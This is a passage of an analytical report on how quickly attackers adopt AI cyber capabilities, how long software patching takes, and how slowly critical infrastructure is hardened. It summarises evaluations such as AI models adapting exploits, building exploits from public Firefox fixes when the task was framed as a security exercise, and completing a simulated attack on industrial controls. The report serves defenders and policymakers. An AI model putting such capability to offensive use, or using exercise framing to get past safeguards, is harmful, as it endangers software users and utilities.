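|---|---|---|---|
| First documented criminal use of Claude Code | May 2025 | July 2025 | About 2 months |
| First documented state use of Claude Code (GTG-1002) | May 2025 | September 2025 | Just under 4 months |
| Several skilled groups using AI agents | May 2025 | Reported May to September 2026 | About 12 to 16 months |
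| Family scams with cloned voices | January 2023 | Official warning, March 2023 | About 2 months |
| Criminals with an AI-built exploit for an unknown flaw | Model unknown | Reported May 2026 | Unknown |

These lags are counted from the release of guarded products, because both Claude Code attackers used one. They would be much shorter if counted from the release of equivalent open-weight models. AISI found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind in 2025, so an open equivalent of the May 2025 Claude models would have appeared between November 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 came two to six months before that, so its lag counted this way is negative.

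Organisations defending against state hackers can reasonably count from the guarded release and allow two to four months. Those that mainly face ordinary criminals can more reasonably count from the open-weight release, though nobody has yet measured how long after that release routine use begins.

### Two forecasts from 2026

In May 2026, Lee Klarich, chief technology officer of the security company Palo Alto Networks, estimated "a narrow three-to-five-month window" before AI-driven exploits "start to become the new norm" (quoted in R&D World). Palo Alto sells protection against such attacks, so it benefits when customers feel hurried. But the company had also tested Mythos Preview and a version of GPT-5.5 made for cyber work, so Klarich had better information than most forecasters.

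The period Klarich gave ended between August and October. ABC Color's *China, Rusia y Corea del Norte intensifican el uso de IA* (2026) reports that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, thought in May that the race had already begun and that it was a mistake to call it imminent. The two views are compatible if Hultquist meant the first uses and Klarich meant something closer to routine use.

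In one week in October, researchers disclosed so many serious flaws that people began calling the month Black October. They included PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. A researcher had found the pair with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, under an OpenAI programme for vetted defenders. A review by Hacktron found widespread attempts to exploit PHP2Shell but far fewer confirmed break-ins. In one campaign, attackers took full control of 24 firewalls made by Palo Alto in the US, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' computers but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

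On that evidence, Klarich was somewhat early. AI-driven discovery had become normal among well-equipped researchers by October, but the public record does not show that AI-driven exploits had become normal among attackers. His forecast is hard to judge conclusively because he wrote "start to become" and gave no figure to test it against. In mid-November, a month after the window closed, Google published a threat report whose title says that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) announced the findings and also promotes Google's own defensive product.

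The other forecast came from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. *'Act now'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on 23 June that the alliance expected AI models specialised for cyber attacks within months and wanted a response from the whole of society. The forecast about models was mostly right, and perhaps too cautious, because vetted defenders already had specialised cyber models in May and anyone could download GLM-5.3 by the end of August. The events of October don't settle whether criminals would use such models at scale.

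### Could attackers have used PHP2Shell more widely?

Millions of servers were vulnerable to PHP2Shell, but few break-ins were confirmed, so some security professionals called the danger overhyped. Hacktron ran an experiment to test another explanation for the small number of confirmed break-ins, that each target needs its own version of the exploit and the models attackers can freely use are not good enough to produce one.

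It gave five models a working exploit for one system and asked each to adapt it to a different, isolated system that Hacktron had set up. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in about three and a half hours and GPT-5.6 Sol in just over six, costing $100 and $131 respectively. The other three models, all from open-weight developers, failed after 18 to 20 hours. GLM-5.3 came closest, with a version that worked in its own workspace but not against the remote target. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $120 and never completed the first step.

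Hacktron reports only one result per model on one target, so its experiment cannot show how often each model would succeed. But the result matches longer tests by AISI and Vals, in which open models also fell behind as the task grew more complicated. Hacktron's *open weight models vs frontier models* compared models in July on the simpler job of finding flaws, and the open ones trailed only narrowly.

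If Hacktron is right, ordinary criminals can already use open models to exploit common, easy flaws, but systems with harder flaws are still protected because few attackers can exploit them. That protection would end when an open model catches up with frontier models. Criminals could also use a frontier model before then, but the developer might trace them.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been tolerable in April?

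In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, who defends open models, argued for a low estimate of the danger. In April, prominent people had warned of terrible consequences if criminals got hold of Mythos Preview. The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic wrote that the fallout from the spread of such abilities could be severe. Lambert replied that events had since tested these warnings. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, anyone could download it, and more than a month later there was little public sign of change. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos's weights in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

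Black October followed, and on 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it and was not a cyber expert. He no longer thought "fine" was quite the right word for a forced and expensive change in how the industry handles software. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had soberly predicted a period of instability.

Some critics told Lambert that the frontier AI community had never predicted a true disaster. He answered with the April quotations and argued that what matters is how the public and the federal government understood the warnings. He had also accused leading opponents of open models of fear-mongering. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* had observed in August that most AI safety organisations were staying neutral on the subject.

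Others had doubted the most alarming descriptions of Mythos well before October. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that it was probably the best model for finding flaws but not unbeatable, and that its real strength was writing working exploits. Kapoor and Narayanan see reason for calm because security tools that find flaws at superhuman scale have been free to download for years and defenders ended up benefiting from them, although for a painful period teenagers could knock major websites offline.

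Lambert may be right about April, but the quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are poor evidence for it. In Hacktron's experiment, GLM-5.3 failed at the kind of hard exploit-writing for which Stamos singled out Mythos, although Hacktron used a later version of Mythos than April's. If the two models differ in this ability, GLM-5.3's release doesn't show what releasing Mythos would have done. Defenders also had almost five months between the Mythos announcement and GLM-5.3's release, and some used Mythos in that time to find and fix flaws. An open release in April would have removed that head start.

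A month or so is also a short time to wait. If the first serious attack arrives at random, after four months on average, the chance of seeing none in the first five weeks is about 75% (e^−0.29). We should therefore expect to see no attacks in that time even if some are on their way. Disclosure can add to the delay, as GTG-1002 became public two months after Anthropic detected it.

A better argument for Lambert's conclusion is that lack of capability is not the only thing that limits attackers. Hacktron's researcher believes a determined attacker with current models could probably break into most of America's 500 largest companies, but says nothing close to this is happening. The risk of prison and the difficulty of making money from attacks would have restrained criminals in April too, though they would have restrained a hostile state much less.

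### Why biology has no such record

Researchers can measure how quickly attackers adopt new cyber capabilities because attacks are frequent and leave evidence. Security companies run decoy computers that record thousands of attempts, including failures, and a model's developer may hold logs of the attacker's requests. Adoption is harder to measure for biological attacks, which are extremely rare and can't be attracted with decoys. Someone preparing one could work for months without any outside contact that looks suspicious, and a failed attempt might never be discovered. Even after an outbreak, investigators could struggle to tell whether it was deliberate, let alone whether a chatbot had helped.

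The delay in biological attacks also has a different cause from the delay in cyber attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still has to obtain materials, gain access to specialised equipment and apply practical know-how that is hard to learn from text. AI may speed up the planning but leave this work almost as slow as before. A cyber lag of two to four months therefore can't be used to estimate the biological lag.

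Statistics give another reason to treat an absence of attacks as weak evidence of safety here. If attacks occur at random at a rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). Setting this to 5% gives λ ≈ 3/T as the highest rate that is still plausible after T years without an attack. Even 16 months without an attack, roughly the time since OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, would be compatible with a true rate of about two a year. Attacks at that rate would be catastrophic if even a few of them spread.

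Software defenders can learn from small early attacks and adjust before worse ones arrive, but the first documented use of a contagious pathogen could be a disaster. A cautious health ministry would therefore assume that an attacker starts as soon as the capability is available and that the only delay is the laboratory work.

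## How long software fixes take to reach the systems that need them

After someone finds a flaw in a program, several groups have to act before a fix protects anyone. Someone must confirm the flaw and report it privately. The program's maintainers then write and announce a fix, other companies build the corrected code into their own products, and users test and install the updated software.

### From discovery to a fix

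Software flaws used to take a long time to find. Two of the bugs Mozilla found in its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos Preview were 15 and 20 years old, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026). By spring 2026, Anthropic was using the same model to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reporting about 25 verified flaws a day. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* summarises a study by the security company Tuskira of what happened to 1,596 of these flaws over nine weeks.

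Outside security firms sorted the findings before maintainers saw them, and about 91% of the findings they checked were genuine. Checking findings takes little human time when a program can do it. Mozilla's system kept its model working on a suspected memory flaw until the model triggered an error detector, and engineers saw fewer than 15 false alarms in total.

The median time for a maintainer to acknowledge a private report was about five hours. How long the fix takes to write depends much more on who is available. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* describes how Mozilla's engineers began adding fixes within hours of receiving an early batch of bugs from Anthropic's researchers. But shipping the fixes for the 271 bugs that Mythos Preview found later took more than 100 contributors, and some critical open-source projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers. When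 Tuskira took its count, maintainers had publicly fixed about 6% of the flaws in its study. The true share is probably higher, because some maintainers ship fixes without mentioning them.

### From the fix to the user's machine

Maintainers normally announce a flaw in an advisory, a public notice that names the versions people need to update. Most companies start serious work on a flaw only when the advisory appears. About 95% of the flaws in Tuskira's study had no advisory yet.

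Distributors then have to apply the fix, because many products contain copies of other people's code and each copy needs its own update. A flaw in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing library, can affect 18 or more other packages. Hacktron gives dates for the fixes to a flaw in Brotli, Google's data-compression software. Google released its fix on 21 October 2026, Microsoft updated its .NET software four days later, and Amazon scheduled the last of its automatic cloud updates for 30 and 31 October.

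Companies then test the update, because a fix can break something else. For example, a stricter check on incoming data may reject files that used to work. Testing commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages and longer for regulated software or computers built into equipment.

Tuskira estimates that the stages from a private report of a flaw to a fix running inside a company should take three to five months in total. Tuskira promotes its own method for deciding which flaws to fix first. Gunnar Hellekson, who runs Red Hat's enterprise Linux business, estimated in TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* that America's 500 largest companies take over 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. This shorter figure leaves out the time before a patch exists, and Red Hat was launching a paid repair service when he gave it.

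### What breach data show about installation

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) measures the installation stage across thousands of organisations. In the 2026 edition, attackers got in through a software flaw in 31% of breaches, more than by any other route (Tenable, *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026*, 2026).

Verizon's study tracks flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) set up the catalogue in 2021 and by default gave federal agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws on it. Most organisations are much slower. CyberScoop reports that the study covered more than 13,000 organisations, which fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

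The 43-day median probably covers only the repairs that organisations finished, since a median across all the flaws can't be calculated while three-quarters of them are still open. If so, only about 13% of all repairs were complete after six weeks. The share of protected machines must have been higher, because an organisation that has updated all but one of its computers presumably still counts as unfinished.

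Verizon attributes the decline to the growing number of flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. CPO Magazine reports that organisations had 50% more flaws to patch than the year before. Fixing 26% of this larger number is equivalent to fixing 39% of the previous year's total, close to the 38% they fixed that year. Organisations may therefore be fixing about as many flaws as before while the number left unfixed grows. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) similarly describes defenders who work harder than ever and still fall behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, contributed more than a billion repair records to the study and sells software for managing such repairs.

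Verizon's data end in October 2025, before AI models began finding flaws by the thousand.

### How a fix gives the flaw away

A software fix changes the faulty code, so anyone who compares the old and new versions can see what changed. Working out an attack from that comparison used to take expertise that few people had. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Mythos Preview built 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes without human help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code Microsoft does not publish.

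The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines. Even a browser that updates itself has one, because open-source developers usually add a fix to the public code before they ship the new version. Mozilla describes such changes as ordinary improvements. It also normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

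Researchers at Epoch AI tested whether this discretion still works. They gave GLM-5.3 a copy of Firefox and only the information available when Mozilla released that version (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive*). They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then gave it no further help (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*). The model had up to 48 hours to make a web page that took a file from a visitor's computer.

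GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took about 12 hours, and computing cost about $1,000 per version. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an attacker who needed two days would still have most of the week to use the result. The researchers presented the task as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

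Published fixes were not enough to attack the most recent versions. The model also needed a second, previously unknown flaw, which it rediscovered in every attempt. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October, which should make similar attacks harder. The same method failed against Google's Chrome after about $100,000 of computing, although Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe. The $1,000 excludes the cost of preparation. Total spending on Firefox, including building a realistic test environment, exceeded $100,000.

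Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, releasing them faster, and not publishing several at once if attackers could combine the flaws they fix. Mozilla has adopted part of this advice. Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps* that it plans to stagger fixes to different layers of Firefox's defences, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues to the next. Router and phone makers have a harder problem, because their updates often take weeks or months to reach users.

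### Has the time to exploit really collapsed?

The time to exploit is the time from public disclosure of a flaw to its first known use in an attack. The most alarming figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig. Press accounts of its figures differ. Verdict reports that the median fell from 771 days in 2018 to four hours in 2024, while Tom's Hardware reports a fall from one year to one day. For 2021, Resilient Cyber gives 84 days, but the site's later table gives 68.

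This is partly because the site has changed its method. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* covers only flaws that attackers have used, whereas an earlier method also counted the date when someone posted demonstration code. The table below gives the newer figures, as of May 2026.

| Year of the flaw | Median time to exploit (days) | Mean (days) | Exploited flaws | Exploited by the day of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
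| 2018 | 771 | 830 | 273 | 19% |
| 2021 | 68 | 304 | 486 | 31% |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 127 | 505 | 42% |
| 2024 | 0.5 | 53 | 620 | 48% |
| 2025 | 0 | 21 | 483 | 54% |
| 2026 | 0 | 2.4 | 44 | 68% |

The early figures are probably too high. Few people kept systematic records of exploited flaws in 2018, and the Clock often uses the date a flaw entered a catalogue as the date of the attack. CISA's catalogue opened only in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers used within days of its disclosure in July 2018 could be recorded as exploited about 1,200 days after disclosure. The site reduces this error by using earlier dates from another database where it can.

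The recent figures are too low because they cannot yet include long delays between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. By May 2026, a flaw disclosed on 1 January 2025 could show a delay of at most about 16 months, so the 2025 median could not have reached the 2018 median of 771 days. The 2026 figure is even less reliable because it covers only 44 flaws, all disclosed within the previous few months.

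Counting only the flaws that attackers used by the day of disclosure avoids the second problem, since later attacks cannot change that number. Multiplying out the table gives about 52 such flaws for 2018, 298 for 2024 and 261 for 2025. The large rise since 2018 looks real, though better record-keeping must account for some of it. The number fell between 2024 and 2025. The percentage rose only because the table contains fewer late attacks on 2025 flaws, as would be expected if the data were incomplete.

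The table also covers only about 1.5% of all published flaws. A median of zero means that attackers who use a flaw tend to start immediately. Attackers never use most flaws, so a typical new flaw does not come under attack on its first day.

Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, also criticises the dates. The official record of a flaw may appear after the flaw itself is public, so an attack between those dates looks like a zero-day, an attack that came before disclosure. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that competes with some of the Clock's sources. VulnDB listed 89 zero-days for 2024, while the Clock showed 320 at the time.

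A separate series from Mandiant, Google's security company, suggests a smaller fall. The mean time to exploit fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates it at −7 days for 2025, meaning that the first attack came, on average, a week before the patch. Mandiant's figures therefore support a serious fall, from about two months to nothing, but not one from more than two years.

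Patching is still useful when the average is negative, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for a long time can pull the mean below zero, and other attackers may arrive only after the fix. Mandiant found at least two groups using a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches of July 2025, and three more that started afterwards. Later attackers can also be very quick. *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure* (Arghire, 2026) reported that in September 2026 attackers began using a critical flaw in GitLab, a system for storing and managing code, one day after its disclosure.

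### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP2Shell, the pair of PHP flaws, shows how uncertain the time to exploit can be, even in a well-documented case. A security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024 (Silcock, *Is this the new cyber normal?*, 2026). The PHP Foundation left it unfixed because it had more pressing concerns, could not agree on a repair and saw no practical way to attack it. Two teams using AI models later found a practical attack.

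- On 17 October, one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws. Amazon does not know how the attacker got the details so early.
- On 20 October, after leaks, PHP's developers announced a critical release for the next day, a day sooner than planned.
- On 21 October they published the fix. The PHP Foundation complained that the software company Chainguard had published its own fixes six hours too soon.
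- On 26 October, CISA added both flaws to its catalogue.

The time to exploit is −4 days when measured to the attempt that Amazon saw and +5 days when measured to CISA's listing. A dataset that used CISA's dates would therefore put the first attack nine days too late.

Hacktron cites figures from the cloud security company Wiz showing that the number of vulnerable machines exposed to the internet fell by about 67% in the first week. But nearly half of the affected organisations were still vulnerable because they had not fixed everything. Distributors were further behind. On 28 October, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre was tracking 757 products that might contain the flaws, and listed 144 as fixed, 218 as confirmed vulnerable and 354 as still under investigation.

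Other serious flaws became public in the same week, and their timelines varied widely.

| Flaw | Fix or block | Attacks known by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Brotli data compression | 21 October | CISA listed it as exploited on 27 October; few public details |
| Plex media server | Early August | Confirmed attacks from 17 October |
| GitLab, new flaw | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab, earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts detected |
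| Keys of eMudhra, which issues website certificates | 17 October | None confirmed |

A report that attackers have exploited a flaw may mean only that they tried. Palo Alto Networks confirmed PHP2Shell attacks on its firewalls, but Wiz had seen no attack succeed from start to finish in its own data. The threat-intelligence company ELLIO recorded an attempt to exploit Brotli and replayed it 50 times in a laboratory, and the last step failed every time. The next day, CISA listed Brotli as exploited, possibly based on other evidence.

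Installing an update does not always install the fix. Alpine Linux, an operating system project, first upgraded its GitLab server to the wrong release. It then installed the right one but was still vulnerable, because GitLab had put the fix in its own copy of the Ruby programming language and Alpine used the standard one.

The eMudhra repair was far quicker because browser makers could carry it out centrally. Chrome blocked the compromised keys within two hours of the report.

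### Lead times for one flaw and for a backlog

Owners can patch about two-thirds of exposed machines within a week when there is a single urgent flaw, a fix is ready and the flaw is well publicised. Patching will probably slow after that because the most attentive owners patch first, so coverage after two weeks is likely to fall short of the almost 90% that a constant pace would give (1 − 0.33² ≈ 0.89). Going by Verizon's median and Hellekson's estimate, six weeks is a more realistic allowance for an organisation to finish its own repairs. These figures don't show when the last tenth of machines will be safe. Plex's fix had been out for more than two months when attackers started taking over servers that still lacked it.

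A model that can find one hidden flaw can find thousands, so an AI finding usually means a backlog. Tuskira's figure of three to five months is closer to a minimum, because it covers a single flaw and leaves out time spent in the queue. Maintainers in Tuskira's study publicly fixed about 1.5 flaws a day. At that rate, the roughly 1,500 still open would take about 1,000 days to fix, or nearly three years, even if nobody found any more.

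That calculation is pessimistic in some respects. It leaves out quiet fixes, and maintainers may get more help. Red Hat and IBM have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to write and distribute repairs. Companies also don't need to fix everything at once. Tuskira gives the example of a critical flaw in nginx, a web server program, that appears to affect 1,200 installations, of which only three are open to the public, configured in a vulnerable way and not shielded by another protection.

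A rough planning range is three to five months for the flaws a company prioritises and one to three years for the whole backlog. The longer range assumes that companies can install fixes as fast as maintainers write them, but Verizon's data suggest they can't, since organisations completed about the same number of repairs when they had 50% more to do.

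## How long critical infrastructure takes to harden

A power station or waterworks may need a year to install a security fix that an office can install within days. The delay comes from operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switchgear. Some of these computers will never receive a fix, so utilities also have to change how they connect and monitor them and how they recover from failures.

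### Why control equipment is slow to update

A utility usually buys a controller along with the pump or turbine it runs and may keep both for decades, long after the manufacturer has stopped writing updates, whereas a company might replace its office computers every five years. The cybersecurity company Securin studied 236 suppliers to US water facilities and found that 42% of the security flaws had no fix, according to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*.

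When a fix exists, the manufacturer normally has to certify that its control software still works with the fix, and a utility that installs it early may lose the manufacturer's support. Engineers at the plant then run their own safety tests, because a controller that freezes could stop a pump or leave a valve open. Installing the fix often requires shutting equipment down, so plants save updates for planned outages.

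The waits for certification and for a maintenance shutdown add up. Suppose certification takes two months and the plant shuts down for maintenance once a year. A fix is then delayed by 8 months on average (2 + 12/2), and by 14 months if certification finishes just after a shutdown. By comparison, the median Verizon reported for ordinary software was 43 days.

Many utilities also have nobody whose main job is security. *‘Frightening’ cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* (Willson, 2026) reports that the US has 150,000 drinking-water and wastewater providers, most of them small. A former White House cyber official quoted in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity* (2026) says small utilities typically have one to three technical employees, who cover several roles and rely heavily on contractors. Fewer than a quarter of water and wastewater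 utilities assess their cyber risks every year, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Whitehouse Highlights Urgent Cyber Threats to U.S. Water Systems*.

### A grid standard from order to compliance

The security rules for the US power grid long concentrated on the edge of each control network, so an intruder who got past the edge, or who arrived through a trusted supplier, could go unnoticed inside. In January 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered a new standard to close this gap, requiring utilities to monitor traffic between the devices within their control networks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) develops these standards and submits them to FERC for approval.

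The result was a standard called CIP-015-1.

| Date | Step | Months since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2023 | FERC orders NERC to write a standard | 0 |
| 24 June 2024 | NERC submits CIP-015-1 | 17 |
| 19 September 2024 | FERC proposes to approve it | 20 |
| 26 June 2025 | FERC approves it | 29 |
| 2 September 2025 | The approval takes effect | 31 |
| 1 October 2028 | Certain control centres must comply | 68 |
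| 1 October 2030 | Everyone else covered must comply | 92 |

Control centres that monitor and manage the grid in real time must comply with CIP-015-1, the standard for internal network security monitoring, from 1 October 2028. Inside Privacy's *FERC finalizes new internal network security monitoring requirements for bulk electric systems* gives the rule behind that date, which is the first calendar quarter that begins at least 36 months after 2 September 2025. Brooks's *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved* gives the same date. Other utilities get 24 months more. Most of these dates appear in FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), and Georgoulis's *Internal Network Security Monitoring* gives the day of approval.

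The total is therefore five years and eight months for the first group and seven years and eight months for the second. Writing and approving the standard took 29 months, and the rest is time for utilities to comply. Nobody who commented on FERC's proposal opposed approving the standard, so political resistance doesn't explain the length. Some utilities will finish early, so protection will build up before the deadlines.

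Even full compliance will leave gaps. The standard covers the systems that matter most to the grid and those of medium importance that outsiders can reach over a network, but not the many systems that NERC classes as low impact. It also leaves out equipment outside the protected zone that controls who can log in or enter the building, although FERC had meant to include it. NERC's *Project 2025-02 Internal Network Security Monitoring Standard Revision* records that FERC gave NERC until 1 September 2026 to submit an extension covering this equipment. The extension will then need FERC's approval and its own compliance period.

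Power-industry associations opposed the extension. They argued that utilities lacked the money, equipment and staff for it, and that more monitoring would overwhelm operators with false alarms. They proposed waiting until the first standard was in place, then studying whether the extension was needed. The worry about staff is plausible, since the same few specialists would have to do the installation work for both. But waiting for the study would probably have delayed even the decision until after October 2028.

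Monitoring can also only reveal an attack in progress. Somebody still has to read the alert and stop the intruder.

### The water rule that lasted seven months

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to require cybersecurity checks of public water systems without taking years to write a new rule. States already had to audit these systems periodically, in what the EPA calls sanitary surveys. On 3 March 2023 the agency issued a memorandum interpreting the existing rules to mean that these audits must include the cybersecurity of operational technology.

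On 17 April, Arkansas, Missouri and Iowa asked a federal appeals court to review the memorandum, according to the law firm Mitchell Williams. The court suspended it on 12 July, and the EPA withdrew it on 11 October because of the litigation, as Fox (2023) told state officials in *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*. After seven months, the quick route had left water systems with no requirement of this kind, whereas the slower route used for the power grid had produced a binding standard, though with distant deadlines.

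In late July 2026 hackers began a coordinated series of attacks on American water utilities. Willson counted at least 30 affected systems in 12 states by 10 August, while TechRadar reported more than 30 in Minnesota alone. In Braham, a Minnesota town of fewer than 2,000 people, the hackers shut down the controls of the treatment plant and well, and officials asked residents to save water until the system was working again hours later. No major problems with drinking water safety were reported. Some experts linked the attacks to Iran. The weaknesses were basic, and a former CISA official said the remedies had been known for decades.

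The attacks revived the argument over regulation, which was still unsettled by the autumn. On 10 August two Democratic senators introduced the Water Cyber Shield Act, which would let the EPA assess water systems and order them to correct serious weaknesses. It would also authorise $300 million a year for improvements, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Bill Would Expand EPA’s Cyber Authority Over Water Systems*. That would average $2,000 for each of the 150,000 providers, though the bill would put poorer utilities first.

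The Republican chair of the Senate committee responsible for water called the attacks frightening but argued that utilities needed resources. Her point is fair for a town with one technician, who can't carry out a requirement without time or help. But voluntary advice had been available for years, and many utilities had not followed even the cheap parts of it.

As a compromise, the American Water Works Association's *AWWA urges expanded U.S. cybersecurity support, measures* (2026) asks Congress for an independent body that would write minimum cybersecurity requirements under EPA oversight, much as NERC does for electricity under FERC. If this body moved at NERC's pace, an order given in January 2027 would bind the first utilities in September 2032.

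Voluntary programmes are quicker to start but reach few utilities. In 2025, the EPA removed 350 weaknesses at 277 water systems (WaterWorld, *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025*), which is fewer than one in 500. A new Water Watch Center opened in August 2026, and just over 100 systems had contacted it by late November (Teale, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help*).

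### What the Cooling Tower simulation tested

The UK's AISI built a simulation called Cooling Tower to test whether an AI model could attack an industrial control system without human help. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack. The simulated network contains ordinary computers and control equipment, and a model has to get through both.

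Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete the attack at first. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) warned against finding this reassuring, because the model had got stuck among the ordinary computers, so its failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial controls. Anthropic then gave AISI a later version of the model, which completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to do so, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

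The April result went out of date in about a month, even though no new model had been released. Anyone using evaluations to time a defence would need to know which model and version the testers had.

AISI notes that its simulated networks were small and that Mythos Preview started with access to them. The networks had no security staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts. The result therefore does not show that Mythos Preview could break into a real utility or escape notice once inside. It also does not show that the model could overcome engineers who switch to manual control, or the mechanical safety devices that many plants have.

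How much these omissions matter depends on the target. A large grid operator has people and tools that the simulation lacked, and CIP-015 will add more. A small waterworks with one technician and no monitoring looks more like the simulation, at least once an attacker is inside. The simulation also cannot measure the value of keeping controllers off the internet, because it begins after an attacker has gained access.

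FERC ordered better monitoring about 40 months before the May result, and the first deadline falls more than two years after that result. A regulator that waited for an AI finding before starting would have had a much later deadline.

### Spare equipment and recovery

Since hardening takes years, some attacks may succeed in the meantime, and the damage then depends on how quickly the utility can restore service. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, k the harm done by each day without service and R the number of days to restore it, the expected harm of the attack is roughly

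p · k · R

Cutting R from 30 days to 3 reduces the expected harm by 90%, even if the attack is just as likely to succeed. The benefit may be larger, because the later days of an outage tend to be worse. For example, a hospital can run on generators only until it needs more fuel.

Large power transformers, which change the voltage of electricity as it moves between power stations, long-distance lines and towns, are among the hardest parts of the power grid to replace. ARPA-E (2026), a research agency of the US Department of Energy, notes that manufacturers make an average of about 1.3 of each design, so a utility can't count on borrowing a spare from its neighbour. The biggest weigh around 400 tons, and few American factories build them.

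In 2010 the average wait for an American-made transformer was 5 to 12 months, according to a Department of Energy study cited in ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. By 2024 utilities were waiting two to four years, and one American factory quoted five, according to *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by NIAC, the council that advises the US president on infrastructure. For transformers that connect power stations to the grid, the wait rose from an average of 143 weeks in 2024 to more than 160 weeks, or just over three years, in early 2026, ColoradoBiz reports. Data centres are adding to the demand.

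Grid operators can often reroute power around a lost transformer, so losing one need not cause a three-year blackout. The danger is losing several at once. Cyberattacks have so far not been the main reason to hold spares, and Hammer notes in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default* that none has yet blacked out the US grid. Because storms and physical attacks damage transformers too, spares are easier to justify before anyone is sure about the AI threat. Designing transformers to fit more than one site could shorten the wait for replacements, and ARPA-E lists such designs among the technologies it wants to develop.

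### What utilities can do in weeks and what takes years

| Measure | Lead time for one utility | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the open internet | Days to weeks | Finding connections that nobody recorded |
| Change default and shared passwords | Days to weeks | Visiting scattered sites |
| Make offline backups and test them | Weeks | Staff time |
| Prepare and practise manual operation | Weeks | Too few trained people |
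| Monitor traffic inside the control network | 3 to 5 years allowed after approval of CIP-015 | Money, equipment and specialists |
| Obtain a spare large transformer | 2 to 4 years from the order | Custom designs and few factories |
| Replace obsolete controllers | Years, often at the next major refurbishment | Outages and safety testing |

A single utility could probably complete the first four measures in one to two months, though this is an estimate based on the kind of work involved, not a measured time. The other three take roughly two to five years after the order is placed or the rule is approved, and up to eight years counting from when a regulator first asks for a standard.

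Manual operation has already proved useful. When hackers took over a controller at a water booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in November 2023, the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand, as Hammer recounts. The controller was connected to the internet and still had its factory password. But manual operation needs staff, and utilities have used remote control partly so they can employ fewer. Hammer describes plants where two people now do work that once took six. Such a plant might run by hand for a day or two, but not for a month.

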